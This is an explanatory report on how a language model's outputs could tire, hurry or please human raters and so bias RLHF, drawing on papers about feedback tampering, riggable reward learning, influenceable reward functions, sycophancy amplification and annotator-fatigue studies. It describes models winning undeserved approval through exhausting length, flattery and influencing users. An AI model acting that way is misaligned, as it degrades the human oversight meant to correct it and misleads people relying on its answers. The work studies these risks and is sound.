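# How AI systems could influence the conditions under which people rate them

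## How do people's ratings train a language model, and under what conditions are they given?

Language models such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini learn partly from human ratings. People read a model's outputs and record which one is better, or how good a single one is, and the developer trains the model to produce outputs that people would rate highly. A rating depends on the output, but also on how tired the rater is, how much time they have and what they expect. If a model's outputs can change those conditions, training could favour outputs that make raters easier to please. For this to happen, an output has to affect the rater, the effect has to change the rating, and the rating has to change the trained model. The evidence is much stronger for some of these steps than for others, and weakest for the whole sequence.

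Alba (2023), in *Google's Bard A.I. chatbot is being trained by contractors*, reported that people rating Google's Bard chatbot could have as little as three minutes to audit an answer, and that they did not have to do a "rigorous fact check" when judging helpfulness. Their instructions used doses of lisinopril, a drug for high blood pressure, as an example. Suppose a contractor has three minutes to rate a confident, seven-hundred-word answer about the right dose of lisinopril, and one figure in it is wrong. Reading the answer at an ordinary pace takes nearly all of that time. The contractor notices nothing wrong and marks the answer as helpful. The employer set the deadline, but the model wrote the seven hundred words. A hundred-word answer with the same mistake would have left more than two minutes to look up the dose.

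### From a rating to a trained model

Developers use people's ratings to train a language model through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which starts from a model that already writes fluent text. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) divides the rest of the process into three stages. In the first, the developer fine-tunes the model on curated pairs of prompts and responses.

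The developer then collects ratings. At this point the model is a policy, a rule that assigns probabilities to possible outputs. Because it generates words partly at random, the same prompt yields different outputs on different tries. Raters compare these outputs, and the developer uses their choices to fit a reward model, a separate model that takes a prompt and an output and predicts, as a single number, how well people would rate that output.

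In the last stage the reward model stands in for the raters, since it can score far more outputs than people could read. The policy generates outputs, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring outputs more probable. With no further constraint, this would push the policy towards whatever odd text happened to score highest. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, so that training maximises

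average reward − β × KL(policy, starting model)

Here KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's output probabilities have moved from their starting values, and a larger β penalizes that movement more heavily.

Fitting the reward model requires a rule that connects scores to choices. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model. If outputs A and B have scores r(A) and r(B), then

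P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Suppose A is a short, correct answer about lisinopril with a score of 2, and B is a long answer with a wrong dose and a score of 1. The gap is 1, and the formula predicts that raters will prefer A 73 percent of the time. The prediction would be 50 percent for equal scores and 88 percent for a gap of 2. To fit the scores, the developer starts with the raters' choices and adjusts the scores until the predicted percentages match them. If 73 raters in 100 chose A, the best-fitting gap is ln(73/27), or about 1. Adding ten to both scores changes nothing, because the formula uses only the gap between them.

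The policy that maximises the objective above multiplies the starting odds of A against B by exp(gap/β). If β is 0.1 and the gap is 1, the odds increase by a factor of about 22,000. Real training may not reach this optimum, but the formula shows how a model can become nearly certain to choose A over B when only a moderate majority of raters preferred A.

Some methods skip the reward model and train the policy directly on the comparisons. Developers also use language models, called LLM judges, in place of human raters, and train on tasks that a program can grade, such as writing code that must pass tests. A rater's tiredness or mood directly affects training only when that training relies on human judgement.

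### Comparisons, scores and the people who give them

A choice between two outputs is a pairwise comparison, while a thumbs up or a score out of ten for a single output is an absolute rating. A change in the rater can affect the two formats differently. If a good mood adds half a point to a rater's opinion of everything, the half point cancels out of the Bradley–Terry gap between two compared outputs, but it stays in an absolute rating and is counted as part of the output's quality. Comparisons don't remove the effect of a change that favours one output over the other. For example, a rater too hurried to check facts may judge a wrong answer much more favourably than they otherwise would, while their opinion of the correct answer stays the same.

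A paid annotator works through a queue under written guidelines and usually has no stake in the answer. A user who taps a thumbs-up button asked the question, wants something from the answer, and may already have talked with the model for an hour. Over that hour, the model's outputs can affect the user's mood and expectations much more than a single queue item can affect an annotator's. However, the user has the advantage of not having to meet a quota.

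Some paid work falls between these two. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026), a report for the technology news site 404 Media, describes hundreds of contractors who read real ChatGPT users' prompts for OpenAI. A contractor picks a task from a dashboard, reads the prompt, summarises what the user seems to be asking for, and then rates and critiques several generated responses. Sometimes a summary of the user's earlier activity appears above the prompt. The contractors have to guess what would serve the person who wrote it. One of their instruction guides describes the desired style as "clear, natural and appropriately warm", and other internal documents show contractors training ChatGPT to be less sycophantic, meaning less inclined to agree with or flatter people at the expense of accuracy. As Constantin (2026) noted in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations*,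 Google also has people review some saved Gemini chats, and Anthropic does the same for users who opt in.

### How companies organise the work

Developers get much of this labour through vendors. An estimate in The Nation (2025) put Google's AI workers at up to 12,000, across seven to ten contracting firms. Drawing on internal documents and interviews with contractors, a second 404 Media report, *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026), found that single OpenAI projects can include more than ten thousand people. Using vendors separates developers from the conditions under which people give ratings. Google told Alba in 2023 that its suppliers, as the employers, determine pay, hours and assigned tasks. The contractors did not know where the answers they rated came from or where their feedback went.

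The best recent figures on time per item come from *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a Communications Workers of America report on a survey of 160 data workers in the United States. Among those whose tasks came with an estimated completion time, more than half felt that the estimate was often too short for accurate work. Eighty-seven percent said they regularly received tasks for which they lacked adequate training. A union and an advocacy group ran the survey, and it covers data work in general, including the rating of search results, so it doesn't show how many minutes raters typically have to compare two chatbot answers. The results do suggest that time pressure like the three-minute deadline of 2023 is not limited to a single firm.

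The same survey found a median wage of $15 an hour and a median of 29 paid hours a week. Two thirds of respondents spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks to appear, and only 30 percent were paid for that time. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* cites a 2022 study of platform workers in the Global South who averaged 22.7 hours a week, 7.8 of them unpaid. Raters therefore spend more time at the screen than their paid hours show.

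Some AI training work advertised in 2026, however, pays well. *The AI Training Rate Card*, a running count of advertised rates from the job board AITraining.jobs, listed 3,988 open roles with a stated hourly wage on 4 December 2026. In law, medicine and finance, the best-paying platform advertised $300 an hour and the worst-paying $24. The person rating an answer about drug dosage might now be a well-paid physician or someone with no medical training, like some of Google's contractors in 2023. The rate card covers only advertised pay, not how long raters have for each item.

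Raters' conditions also include vendors' checks on their work. On the OpenAI projects, some contractors review the work of others. Under their instructions, reviewers may not use AI or AI-detection software, and must judge "the overall pattern, not one clue" when they suspect that a colleague has used a chatbot. Very fast work counts as one sign. Two of Cox's sources said that people had lost their jobs over chatbot use, and Mercor, a vendor that employed two of the contractors, said that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has used one. By contrast, Ed Stackhouse, who worked on the 2023 Google ratings for the vendor Appen, told Alba that an automated system flagged people for taking too long, which Google disputed.

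One contractor said they had used AI because they needed "a little boost" in work that brought no joy. A label produced this way comes partly from a chatbot, though the developer counts it as human judgement. Another contractor, who had trained models for various companies, described either choosing at random without paying attention or deliberately picking the worst output. These accounts are anonymous and come from a handful of people, so they cannot show how common either habit is.

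This reporting establishes that some raters work in haste, with little training, or for long hours at a screen. It does not show that any model's output caused these conditions, and experiments would be needed to tell whether they change the ratings. How the ratings are used in training is also not fully public. Google said in 2023 that such ratings did not "directly impact" its models' output and that some of the workers were rating tone and presentation rather than accuracy. This statement is compatible with RLHF, in which ratings affect a model indirectly through a reward model, but it does not confirm that Google used the ratings that way.

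### Rating conditions and rater state

Rater state means the rater's tiredness, mood, attention and expectations at the moment of rating. Rating conditions include the rater's state as well as the time allowed, the workload, the interface and the items that came before. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk use "annotation conditions" for the external circumstances alone, but the idea is still that one person may judge the same pair of outputs differently at nine in the morning than at the end of a shift.

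Their paper adds this to the Bradley–Terry model by letting each score depend on the rater's state. The reward model then fits the average of the preferences that raters have in different states. In an invented example, rested raters see a gap of 1 in favour of the correct lisinopril answer, so they prefer it 73 percent of the time. Hurried raters cannot check the dose and like the thoroughness of the longer, incorrect answer. They see a gap of 0.5 in its favour, so they prefer the correct answer only 38 percent of the time. If half the labels come from each group, the correct answer wins 55 percent of comparisons and the fitted gap shrinks from 1 to 0.22. If three quarters of the labels come from hurried raters, the correct answer wins only 47 percent, and the reward model scores the wrong answer higher by 0.14. At a β of 0.1, that gap multiplies the odds of the wrong answer by about four.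 A policy that started out giving each answer equally often would, at the optimum, give the wrong one 80 percent of the time.

Collecting more ratings does not remove a consistent bias, even when raters work independently. The effects of raters' temporary states do average out in a large dataset if they vary independently and centre on a stable preference, and a contractor who chooses at random only weakens the signal. Shared conditions make the problem worse, because raters under the same deadline tend to make the same errors, and a vendor that checks quality by measuring agreement will count those shared errors as a sign of quality.

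Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk offer a hypothesis and a plan for testing it, but they have not yet measured how large such a tilt might be. They note that a practical obstacle is the limited data available for analysis. Datasets typically include the prompt, the outputs and the choice, often a timestamp, and sometimes an identifier for the rater, but usually omit time on task, breaks, workload and earlier items. The strain they describe comes from the work itself, which leaves open whether a model's own outputs could add to it.

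### Three ways to gain approval that an output does not deserve

An output can get a rating that an informed, attentive rater with enough time would not give it. It can mislead the rater about its content, as when the lisinopril answer cites a guideline that does not exist. It can also change the conditions of judgement, for instance by being so long that the rater has no time to check it, or so pleasant that the rater stops looking for faults. Or a model with access to the right computer could alter the recorded ratings, turning a thumbs down into a thumbs up after the rater has finished. Such tampering bypasses human judgement, and developers can guard against it with ordinary computer security. This report is about changes to the conditions of judgement. These leave the record accurate, because the rater really did approve, and the output need not contain any false statements.

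Misleading raters and changing the conditions under which they rate can overlap. A 700-word answer can mislead a rater by burying an error, and also change the conditions by using up the time available to find it. A confident tone implies that the answer is reliable, and it may also make the rater less careful. Sycophancy can also do both. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk treat it as a relation between the content of a response and the beliefs a user has expressed, but flattery may also put the user in a better mood.

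A thought experiment can help separate mistaken approval caused by an output's content from mistaken approval caused by the rating conditions. If a rested rater with an hour to spare and a search engine would still approve the same output, its content is misleading. Otherwise, the conditions caused the approval. This test doesn't show who created those conditions, since the vendor sets deadlines, for example. To find out whether the output changed the conditions, one would compare it with another output that has the same merits and errors, and see which leaves the rater with less time, less attention or more goodwill. The clearest cases involve carryover, the effect of one rated item on the ratings of later ones. If a tedious answer makes a rater careless about the next item, on a different topic, the tedious answer can't have misled the rater about that item's content.

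The training algorithm receives a score for each output and makes high-scoring outputs more likely, whatever the reason for the score. It does this whether or not the model wants approval or contains any representation of raters and their shifts. If long answers score well because hurried raters miss the errors in them, answers get longer. This only requires that outputs vary in length to begin with and that scores vary with length.

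## Why would training reward a model for changing those conditions?

Suppose a model answers 70 percent of questions correctly, and raters approve every correct answer. Rested raters who miss 20 percent of the errors would approve 76 percent of the answers, which is the 70 percent that are right plus a fifth of the 30 percent that are wrong. Tired raters who miss 60 percent of the errors would approve 88 percent. Approval is 12 points higher when the raters are tired, although the model is no more accurate.

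The model would have to answer 85 percent of questions correctly to get 88 percent approval from fresh raters, which means halving its errors. With tired raters, its accuracy could fall to 40 percent and it would still get the original 76 percent approval. Tired raters also weaken the reward for improvement. Each extra percentage point of accuracy adds 0.8 points of approval when raters are fresh and 0.4 when they are tired.

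These figures are invented, but under the same assumptions the gain always equals the share of outputs that are wrong multiplied by the rise in the false approval rate (the share of wrong outputs that raters accept as right). If the model were right 95 percent of the time, the same tiredness in raters would add only 2 points. The incentive is therefore strongest on tasks the model often gets wrong.

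But higher approval for a whole batch of answers isn't enough to make training favour answers that tire raters. The extra approval has to go to the tiring answers themselves. Whether it does depends on the rating format and on how much the training takes into account what happens after each answer.

### Ratings that depend on the rater's state

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk write the state-dependent score of an output as r(x, y | s), where x is the prompt, y is the output and s is the rater's state. A mood bonus that raises the scores of two outputs equally cancels in a pairwise comparison, but it counts in an absolute rating. Suppose the chance of a thumbs up is 1 / (1 + exp(−score)), so that a borderline answer with a score of 0 gets a thumbs up half the time. If a good mood adds 0.4 to the score, that chance rises to about 60 percent. The same bonus raises the chance for an answer with a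 score of 2 from 88 to 92 percent, so a good mood helps borderline answers most.

Tiredness may reduce the weight a rater gives to some qualities more than others. Suppose a rater gives an answer 2 points for being correct and 1 point for being polished. A correct, plain answer scores 2 and a wrong, polished one scores 1, so the rater prefers the correct answer 73 percent of the time. Correctness takes effort to check, while polish is visible at a glance, so suppose tiredness halves the weight on correctness and leaves the weight on polish unchanged. Both answers then score 1, and the rater prefers the correct one only 50 percent of the time. If tiredness halved both weights, the rater would still prefer the correct answer 62 percent of the time. Its lead would shrink, as it does when raters choose more randomly, but a reward model could still learn which answer was better.

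Comparisons also weaken the argument from the opening arithmetic. Suppose a model writes in a brief style and an exhausting one, with equal accuracy and polish, and raters compare one answer in each style. The exhausting answer tires the rater while they judge both answers. If it is wrong and the brief answer is right, tiredness raises its chance of winning from 12 to 27 percent. If it is right and the brief answer is wrong, tiredness lowers its chance from 88 to 73 percent. These two cases are equally common, and when both answers are right or both are wrong, each has an even chance of winning whether or not the rater is tired. On average, the exhausting style therefore gains nothing, whereas it would have gained 12 points with absolute ratings and the false approval rates above.

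In a comparison, then, a policy would benefit from tiring the rater mainly when its answer was worse than the alternative. An exhausting answer could also benefit if it was more polished than the alternative, because tiredness shifts the rater's attention towards polish.

### Learning from people whom the system can influence

Researchers studied this kind of incentive in simpler learning systems before chatbots became common. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) uses the term "feedback tampering" for cases where a system influences how people train or update its reward function. Designers assume that certain conditions hold while they collect feedback, and a system tampers with the reward function if its actions make those conditions fail. This covers more than altering recorded ratings. For example, if developers assume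 that raters have enough attention left to check an answer, an output that exhausts the raters breaks that assumption even though every recorded rating is genuine.

Everitt and colleagues say a system has an instrumental goal to cause an event if it can cause the event and the event increases its reward. They look for such goals by drawing a diagram of causes. For a tired rater, the path would run from the system's output to the rater's state, then to the rating, then to the reward. The incentive can exist only if every arrow on that path is present, and even then the diagram alone cannot establish that it does. The system doesn't need to understand the path. Everitt and colleagues mention a hypothesis that social media algorithms already influence users' emotions to get more likes, which would be an example of a fairly simple system doing this.

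Their running example is a program that moves around a grid, pushing objects into a goal area. The designers want it to collect diamonds, but the reward function mistakenly rewards rocks. The user will correct the mistake if the program visits them, and the program can also step on two squares that change the rewards for rocks and diamonds. A program that maximises the reward it receives makes both rewards positive and collects both rocks and diamonds.

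One remedy is to have the program judge its plans by its current reward function, which removes the benefit of switching to an easier one. But if the program considers how a correction would change its later behaviour, it avoids the user and keeps collecting rocks. A version that ignores those later changes accepts the correction and collects diamonds. Standard RLHF resembles this remedy because developers usually hold the reward model fixed while they train the policy. At that stage, the reward model scores the outputs instead of people, so the outputs cannot tire or please anyone. However, the reward model keeps any bias that raters' states introduced when the developer collected the ratings.

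*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) examines systems that learn what to aim for while already pursuing it. In its example, a child asks a parent which career to pursue and accepts the answer. Success as a banker gives a reward of 10, and success as a doctor gives 1. The mother will say "banker" and the father will say "doctor". A child who maximises reward asks the mother, and that choice determines the goal. The child would still ask her if doing so reduced the reward by 1, because the remaining 9 is more than the 1 from asking the father, even though the reduction makes asking her the worse choice whichever career is right.

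A fresh rater and a tired rater can judge the same response differently. A system that can affect which of them rates its work therefore has some control over the standard it has to meet.

Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process riggable if the system's actions can shift the reward function it should expect to learn. A stricter requirement is that the process be uninfluenceable, meaning that what the system learns depends only on facts outside its control. They use a game of chess to show why the stricter requirement matters. A coin toss decides which side a program plays, and the program is rewarded if that side wins. Before the toss, the program can reverse the reward so that it gets a point for losing instead. White and black are still each the rewarded side half the time, so the process isn't riggable, but the program will reverse the reward because losing on purpose is easier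 than winning. A developer who checked only that average preferences had stayed the same could miss this kind of influence.

In theory, designers can make any such process uninfluenceable by basing it on what the person would have said if the system had not acted on them. For ratings, this would mean predicting the rating a person would give if the model's outputs had not tired, pleased or reassured them. This is difficult in practice, and Armstrong and colleagues conclude that a learning process is almost certainly riggable if people can modify it while it runs.

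Both papers deal mainly with systems that learn and act at the same time. Everitt and colleagues expect many of their results to carry over in some form to systems that learn and act in separate phases, but leave the details for later work. The theory therefore applies more directly to a chatbot that keeps learning from its own users' ratings than to a model that a developer trains once on a fixed set of comparisons.

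### Which effects training can credit to an output

An output can affect ratings far beyond its own, but training cannot reinforce an effect if the resulting reward goes to a different output.

| Where the output changes ratings | When training credits the output for it |
|---|---|
| Its own rating | In all rating-based training |
| Later turns of the same conversation | If training adds up rewards across turns, or uses ratings of whole conversations |
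| Later items in the rater's session | Normally never, because the later items get the reward |
| Later rounds of training | If developers choose between models by their results over several rounds |

The table contains a serious objection to part of the incentive argument. RLHF for language models generally optimises the reward for the next response. If a tedious answer leaves a rater careless, the next item gets the careless rating, and that item may concern another topic and come from another model. The tedious answer doesn't benefit and may lose approval for being tedious, so training on single answers doesn't reward carryover and may discourage it. The objection doesn't apply when an answer affects its own rating, such as when a seven-hundred-word answer takes up a rater's whole three-minute limit.

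Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, tested how reliably learners stay short-sighted in this way. They studied learning systems that change their own future inputs, such as a news recommender that changes what its users like. They note that a system trained on human feedback could improve its performance by making people's preferences easier to satisfy. An incentive of this sort is present if the behaviour would increase reward, revealed if the learner would tend to pick up the behaviour given enough capacity and training, and pursued if the learner actually does it. An incentive can be present for years before a change in the training method leads a learner to pursue it.

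One of their tests is a game that a learner plays against its past self. Cooperating loses the learner half a point now but adds a full point at the next step, much as a tedious answer might lower approval now but make a good rating easier to get next time. A learner that counts only the present reward should never cooperate. Ordinary learning algorithms behaved this way almost every time, which supports the objection about carryover.

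The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners at once and regularly replaces the worst-performing fifth with copies of the best. With large populations, the learners often began to cooperate, although the reward was unchanged. Each learner was still short-sighted, but selection favoured those that had built up benefits for themselves. A developer who ran several versions of a chatbot for a month each and kept the one with the most thumbs up would be selecting in a similar way.

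Learners sometimes cooperated even without such selection. Q-learning is a standard method that estimates the value of each action from experience. When Krueger and colleagues set it to ignore the future entirely, it still cooperated 80 to 90 percent of the time in three out of five runs. This happened because a learner that cooperates now has usually just cooperated, so it also collects the point earned by cooperating on the previous step. Steady cooperation brings 0 points per step and steady defection brings −½, so the learner can estimate a higher value for cooperating even though it doesn't connect the two steps.

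Rating queues could produce the same correlation. Suppose some raters spend the day on outputs from a long-winded version of a model, while others rate a concise version. The first group will be tired from earlier long answers when they rate most of the later ones. If they give absolute ratings and miss more errors, the data will associate long answers with approval, and a reward model will score long answers higher. Training on single answers would then reward carryover after all. Randomly mixing both versions in every queue would remove the association.

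Krueger and colleagues tried a comparable remedy, which they call context swapping. They moved learners between copies of the environment so that each learner's investment benefited its successor. This reduced the unwanted behaviour to near-normal levels in the simple tests, but it did not work in their simulated news recommender, where population-based training had made users' interests drift faster and further. In that simulation, only recommenders with more than 60 percent accuracy showed the added drift. These experiments show that a short-sighted objective can fail to produce short-sighted behaviour, but they don't show how often this happens in RLHF, because they all used toy systems without language models or human raters.

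### Time horizons and changing raters

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) gives the most developed analysis of what time horizon training should use if the aim is to avoid rewarding influence over people. It starts from the Markov decision process, the standard model of decisions over time, in which each action changes the state of the world and earns a reward. The paper's Dynamic Reward version adds a variable θ for the person's cognitive state, which includes preferences, beliefs, emotions and anything else that affects how they evaluate an action. Actions can change θ as well as the world. The rater state in this report is one part of θ.

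Once θ can change, someone has to choose which θ to use for evaluation. In one example, a system can expose a man named Bob to conspiracy theories. Bob rates the first exposure at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who rates each further exposure at +100. Leaving him alone earns 0. If the reward at each step is Bob's rating at that step, influencing him earns a total of −100 over one step, 0 over two and +100 over three. A system that looks three or more steps ahead will therefore turn him into a conspiracy theorist.

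Short horizons are safer in some ways, as Bob's case suggests, but no horizon removes every incentive for influence. A short horizon rules out influence that takes many steps and leaves less time for later gains to outweigh an initial loss in reward. Carroll and colleagues prove that, in a simple class of cases where the person can change only once, influence that leads to higher average ratings in the long run is always optimal if the horizon is long enough. But some influence is rewarded immediately. Clickbait gets a click now and disappoints the user later, so a recommender that looks only one step ahead will choose it, while one with a longer horizon may not. A falsely reassuring answer could work the same way if the user later discovers the mistake and rates the model lower.

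How far ahead RLHF optimizes depends on what counts as a step. If a step is a whole response, standard RLHF optimizes one step ahead. If a step is a single token (a word or part of a word), the rater passes through many states while reading and judges the answer from the last one. An opening sentence can then affect how the rater judges everything after it, and training rewards the answer based on the resulting rating. Carroll and colleagues suggest that, without special measures, such training may lead a model to win over raters by flattering them, sounding authoritative or hiding information. They add that when a third party rates a conversation, the direct incentive is to influence that rater, not the user in the transcript.

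If users rated every turn and training added up those ratings, the objective would resemble the one that goes wrong for Bob. Carroll and colleagues did not know of this being common practice in 2024. Training can also start to optimize for longer-term effects without anyone noticing. Suppose a video site recommends whichever video it predicts will lead to the most total viewing in the session, then retrains its predictor on the results and repeats. Each choice looks like a one-step decision, but if the predictions are accurate and the environment is stable, the cycle converges on the same policy as planning over the whole session. A reward model that learned to predict how users rate a whole conversation, or whether they come back the next day, would similarly include later effects in the score of every answer.

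Another of their examples is a more extreme version of the mood bonus. In the ordinary state, a person gives a system 5 points for leaving them alone and 0 for influencing them. In the influenced state, they give 25 points for leaving them alone and 20 for influencing them. In both states, they prefer being left alone by 5 points. Over three steps, leaving them alone earns 15 points, while influencing them twice and then stopping earns 0 + 20 + 25 = 45. So adding up absolute ratings favours influence that the person objects to in every state. If the person instead compared the two actions within each state, the extra 20 points would cancel.

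Carroll and colleagues compare eight notions of alignment, which differ in whose evaluation counts.

| Notion | Evaluation that counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's state at each step | Rewards moving people into states with higher ratings |
| Final reward | The state at the end, applied to every step | Gives no weight to earlier objections |
| Initial reward | The state at the start | Can lock people into their first views, and can still change them |
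| Natural shifts reward | The states the person would have had without the system | Gives up on helping people improve beyond that course, and can still reward influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | The state at each step, with a ban on altering the person's natural course | May leave the system little to do |
| Myopic reward | The present state, for the next step only | Allows influence that works at once, and limits what the system can do |
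| Privileged reward | One standard that designers consider correct | Someone has to choose the standard, and meeting it may still require influence |
| ParetoUD | Every possible state, each of which must find the result at least as good as inaction | Inaction may be the only option left |

The weakness of initial reward is the least obvious. Carroll and colleagues illustrate it with Derek, who wants above all to be a poet but would hate the life. A system that serves his initial ambition pushes him into poetry, and he becomes someone who dislikes what it did for him.

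They conclude that all eight notions either allow undesirable influence or are too cautious to be practical. This result is less discouraging for the case of tired raters than for those of Bob and Derek. Most people would trust a contractor's judgement of a drug dosage more after a night's sleep than when exhausted, so the rested judgement is a natural standard. It is harder to choose a standard for mood and expectations. A user who has grown fond of a chatbot over an hour may rate it more generously than a stranger would, and it isn't clear that the stranger is right.

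### How a small shift in ratings grows during training

Even a slight effect on raters can matter if training magnifies it. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk follow such an effect through the stages of RLHF. Suppose that a fifth of all ratings come from raters in an altered state, and that this state makes them 15 percentage points more likely to prefer one kind of answer. Across the whole dataset, the preference moves by 0.2 × 15 = 3 points. If raters were evenly split before, 53 percent now choose the favoured kind. The reward model fits this with a difference in scores of

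ln(0.53 / 0.47) ≈ 0.12

The last stage multiplies the odds of the favoured answer by exp(0.12/β), where β is again the strength of the drift penalty. If a policy began by giving both kinds of answer equally often, at the optimum it would give the favoured kind 53 percent of the time with β at 1, 77 percent with β at 0.1, and 92 percent with β at 0.05. So when the drift penalty is weak, a preference that is barely visible in the ratings can become the model's normal behaviour.

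Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a more general result. They apply it to agreement with users' false beliefs, but it covers any measurable feature of an output, such as length or warmth. The change in how common a feature is equals

covariance(feature, exp(reward/β)) / average of exp(reward/β)

with both quantities calculated over the starting model's outputs. The covariance is positive if outputs with the feature tend to have larger values of exp(reward/β). When training pressure is weak, this comes down to whether outputs with the feature have a higher average reward than those without it. The result holds for approval that comes from a rater's tiredness as well as for approval that an answer deserves.

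The result also depends on the starting model, because this kind of optimisation cannot amplify a feature the model never produces. If a tenth of its outputs have the feature and each scores 0.12 higher than an otherwise equal output, a β of 0.1 raises the share to 27 percent. Under strong optimisation pressure, the average reward becomes a poor guide to whether a feature will spread, because exp(reward/β) grows so steeply that a few outputs with extremely high scores can outweigh all the others. Shapira and colleagues show that this can even reverse the direction of the change. A rare style that disarmed raters almost completely could spread even if similar, milder styles had no advantage on average.

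Selecting outputs without further training has a similar effect. In best-of-N sampling, the developer draws N answers to a prompt and keeps the one the reward model scores highest. If a tenth of a model's answers had some feature, and those answers always outscored the rest, the best of 16 would have that feature 81 percent of the time.

More ratings would make the 3-point shift easier to see, but not smaller. Random error in the measured preference is typically about 1.6 points with 1,000 independent comparisons and about 0.16 points with 100,000. The shift doesn't average out because the comparisons share it, so the average settles on 53 percent instead of 50.

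Similarity between raters makes the shift harder to notice. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk consider 1,000 raters in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 between the ratings within each group. Those 1,000 ratings carry as much information as about 48 independent ones, so the typical random error is around 7 points. A developer could easily overlook a 3-point shift in data this noisy, but the reward model would still tend to learn it.

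This calculation takes the raters' altered state as given. If a deadline causes that state, training makes whatever hurried raters favour more common, and the shift stays the same as long as the deadline does. If the favoured answers also cause the state, the shift can grow from one round of ratings to the next. Suppose hurried raters favour long answers, and long answers leave raters short of time. After one round of training the answers are longer, and the share of hurried ratings might rise from a fifth to two fifths. The shift would then double to 6 points, and the difference in scores would double to 0.24. At a β of 0.1, that would turn an even split into 92 percent instead of 77. This requires no foresight in any part of the training, since each round uses only the ratings collected for it.

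Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk describe their parameter values as illustrative, including the correlation between raters, which researchers have not measured directly. The calculation shows how training would respond to a shift of a given size, but experiments on people are needed to establish whether tiredness, haste or mood produces one.

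## Do tiredness and lack of time change the ratings people give?

Studies of people who label images, tweets and news articles have produced conflicting results on whether tiredness and lack of time change ratings. In the largest, which covers millions of labels, workers were almost as accurate at the end of the job as at the start. In a much smaller one from 2026, agreement between annotators fell by about a third in ten weeks. Experiments with time limits have found both better judgements and more false approvals. All of this evidence is about how raters' conditions affect their ratings. Employers, experimenters or the annotators' own schedules determined those conditions, so the evidence can't show whether a model's output could tire or hurry anyone.

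### Long workloads

In *A Glimpse Far into the Future*, Hata, Krishna and colleagues (2017) followed workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, who were helping to label a large collection of images. Some described parts of a picture in short phrases, some wrote questions and answers about pictures, and others checked the answers. The workers wrote more than five million descriptions in nine months, and in three months they wrote about 800,000 question-and-answer pairs and made more than two million checks.

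To look for a decline, the researchers took everyone who had completed at least 100 tasks and compared the start of each person's time on the job with the end.

| Task | Accuracy at the start | Accuracy at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Describing images | 97.9% | 96.6% |
| Writing questions and answers | 88.4% | 87.5% |
| Checking answers | 88.1% | 89.0% |

The median worker in the image description group completed 349 tasks, or about 23 hours of work. People who checked answers got faster, from 4.5 seconds per check to 3.4, without becoming less accurate.

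The workers were under little time pressure, though. They had two and a half hours for a task that took about four minutes, and they could stop whenever they liked. Hata and colleagues suggest that people may have taken a break or quit when they felt tired. The comparison also covers each worker's whole time on the job, often weeks. Someone who became careless every evening would still look steady, because each part of the record mixes mornings and evenings. The study is therefore good evidence against workers slowly wearing down, but it provides little evidence about tiredness within one sitting.

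The measure of accuracy could also have hidden a change that all the workers shared, though a large one is unlikely. A description counted as accurate if most of its checkers said it was, and a checker counted as accurate when they agreed with the majority. If all the checkers had become more lenient together, their agreement would not have fallen. But when new workers voted again on 15,000 items six months later, they reached the same verdict 99.3 percent of the time.

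By contrast, *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026) found that agreement between raters fell sharply as they worked. Three students, all native speakers of the southern African language Setswana, labelled 3,565 tweets as positive, negative, neutral, mixed or indeterminate. After some training, they worked through seven batches of 500. Their agreement, measured by kappa, which is 0 when people agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree, was 0.92 in the first batch and 0.60 in the last. The steepest drop, from 0.82 to 0.64, came between the fourth and fifth batches.

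The students also worked faster over time, with the median gap between labels falling from about 20 seconds in training to under 9 by the sixth batch. The average length of a run of identical labels grew from 1.4 or 1.5 to between 1.7 and 1.9, which Abdulmumin and colleagues read as a sign of labelling on autopilot. That change is modest, since a careful annotator would average about 1.6 if the tweets came in random order with labels in the same proportions as the final dataset. Runs of five or more identical labels are better evidence, and two of the three students produced more of them in the batches where agreement fell most.

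Speed did not explain the fall in agreement among the students. They sped up most between the first and second batches, when agreement held steady, and agreement collapsed after their speed had levelled off. The time gaps were almost identical for tweets they agreed on and tweets they disagreed about, so a vendor that treats fast work as a warning sign could easily suspect the wrong people.

The best predictor of agreement was how close together in time the three students had labelled a tweet. Kappa was 0.98 when all three labelled it within a minute, but 0.65 when more than a day separated the first label from the last. The later batches overlapped with university deadlines, and the students spread them over many more days. Tiredness may have caused the decline in agreement, but so could interruptions or standards that drifted apart. With only three annotators and no answer key, the study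 can't show whose labels got worse.

### Settling for an acceptable answer

Survey researchers call it satisficing when people settle for a good enough answer instead of weighing every option. Tired people may do it, but so may people who are bored or want to earn more per hour. Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023), in *Annotation Sensitivity*, argue that the same shortcuts should affect people who label data. An annotator who satisfices might repeat the previous label or approve anything without an obvious fault.

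Hata and colleagues found that about 7 percent of workers who described images, and 2 percent of those who wrote questions, drifted towards phrases general enough to fit almost any picture. Their work remained factually correct, so checking only its accuracy would have missed the change.

The researchers also tested whether people do only as much as their pay requires. They randomly assigned 1,134 workers a minimum score of either 96 or 70 percent on hidden test questions, below which their work would be rejected, and let only some of them see their scores. Average scores stayed between 93 and 96 percent in every group, so the easier target did not make people careless. But of the 267 workers who had the harder target and could see their scores, 200 stopped once they fell below it. The quality of a workforce's output can therefore stay steady partly because weaker workers leave.

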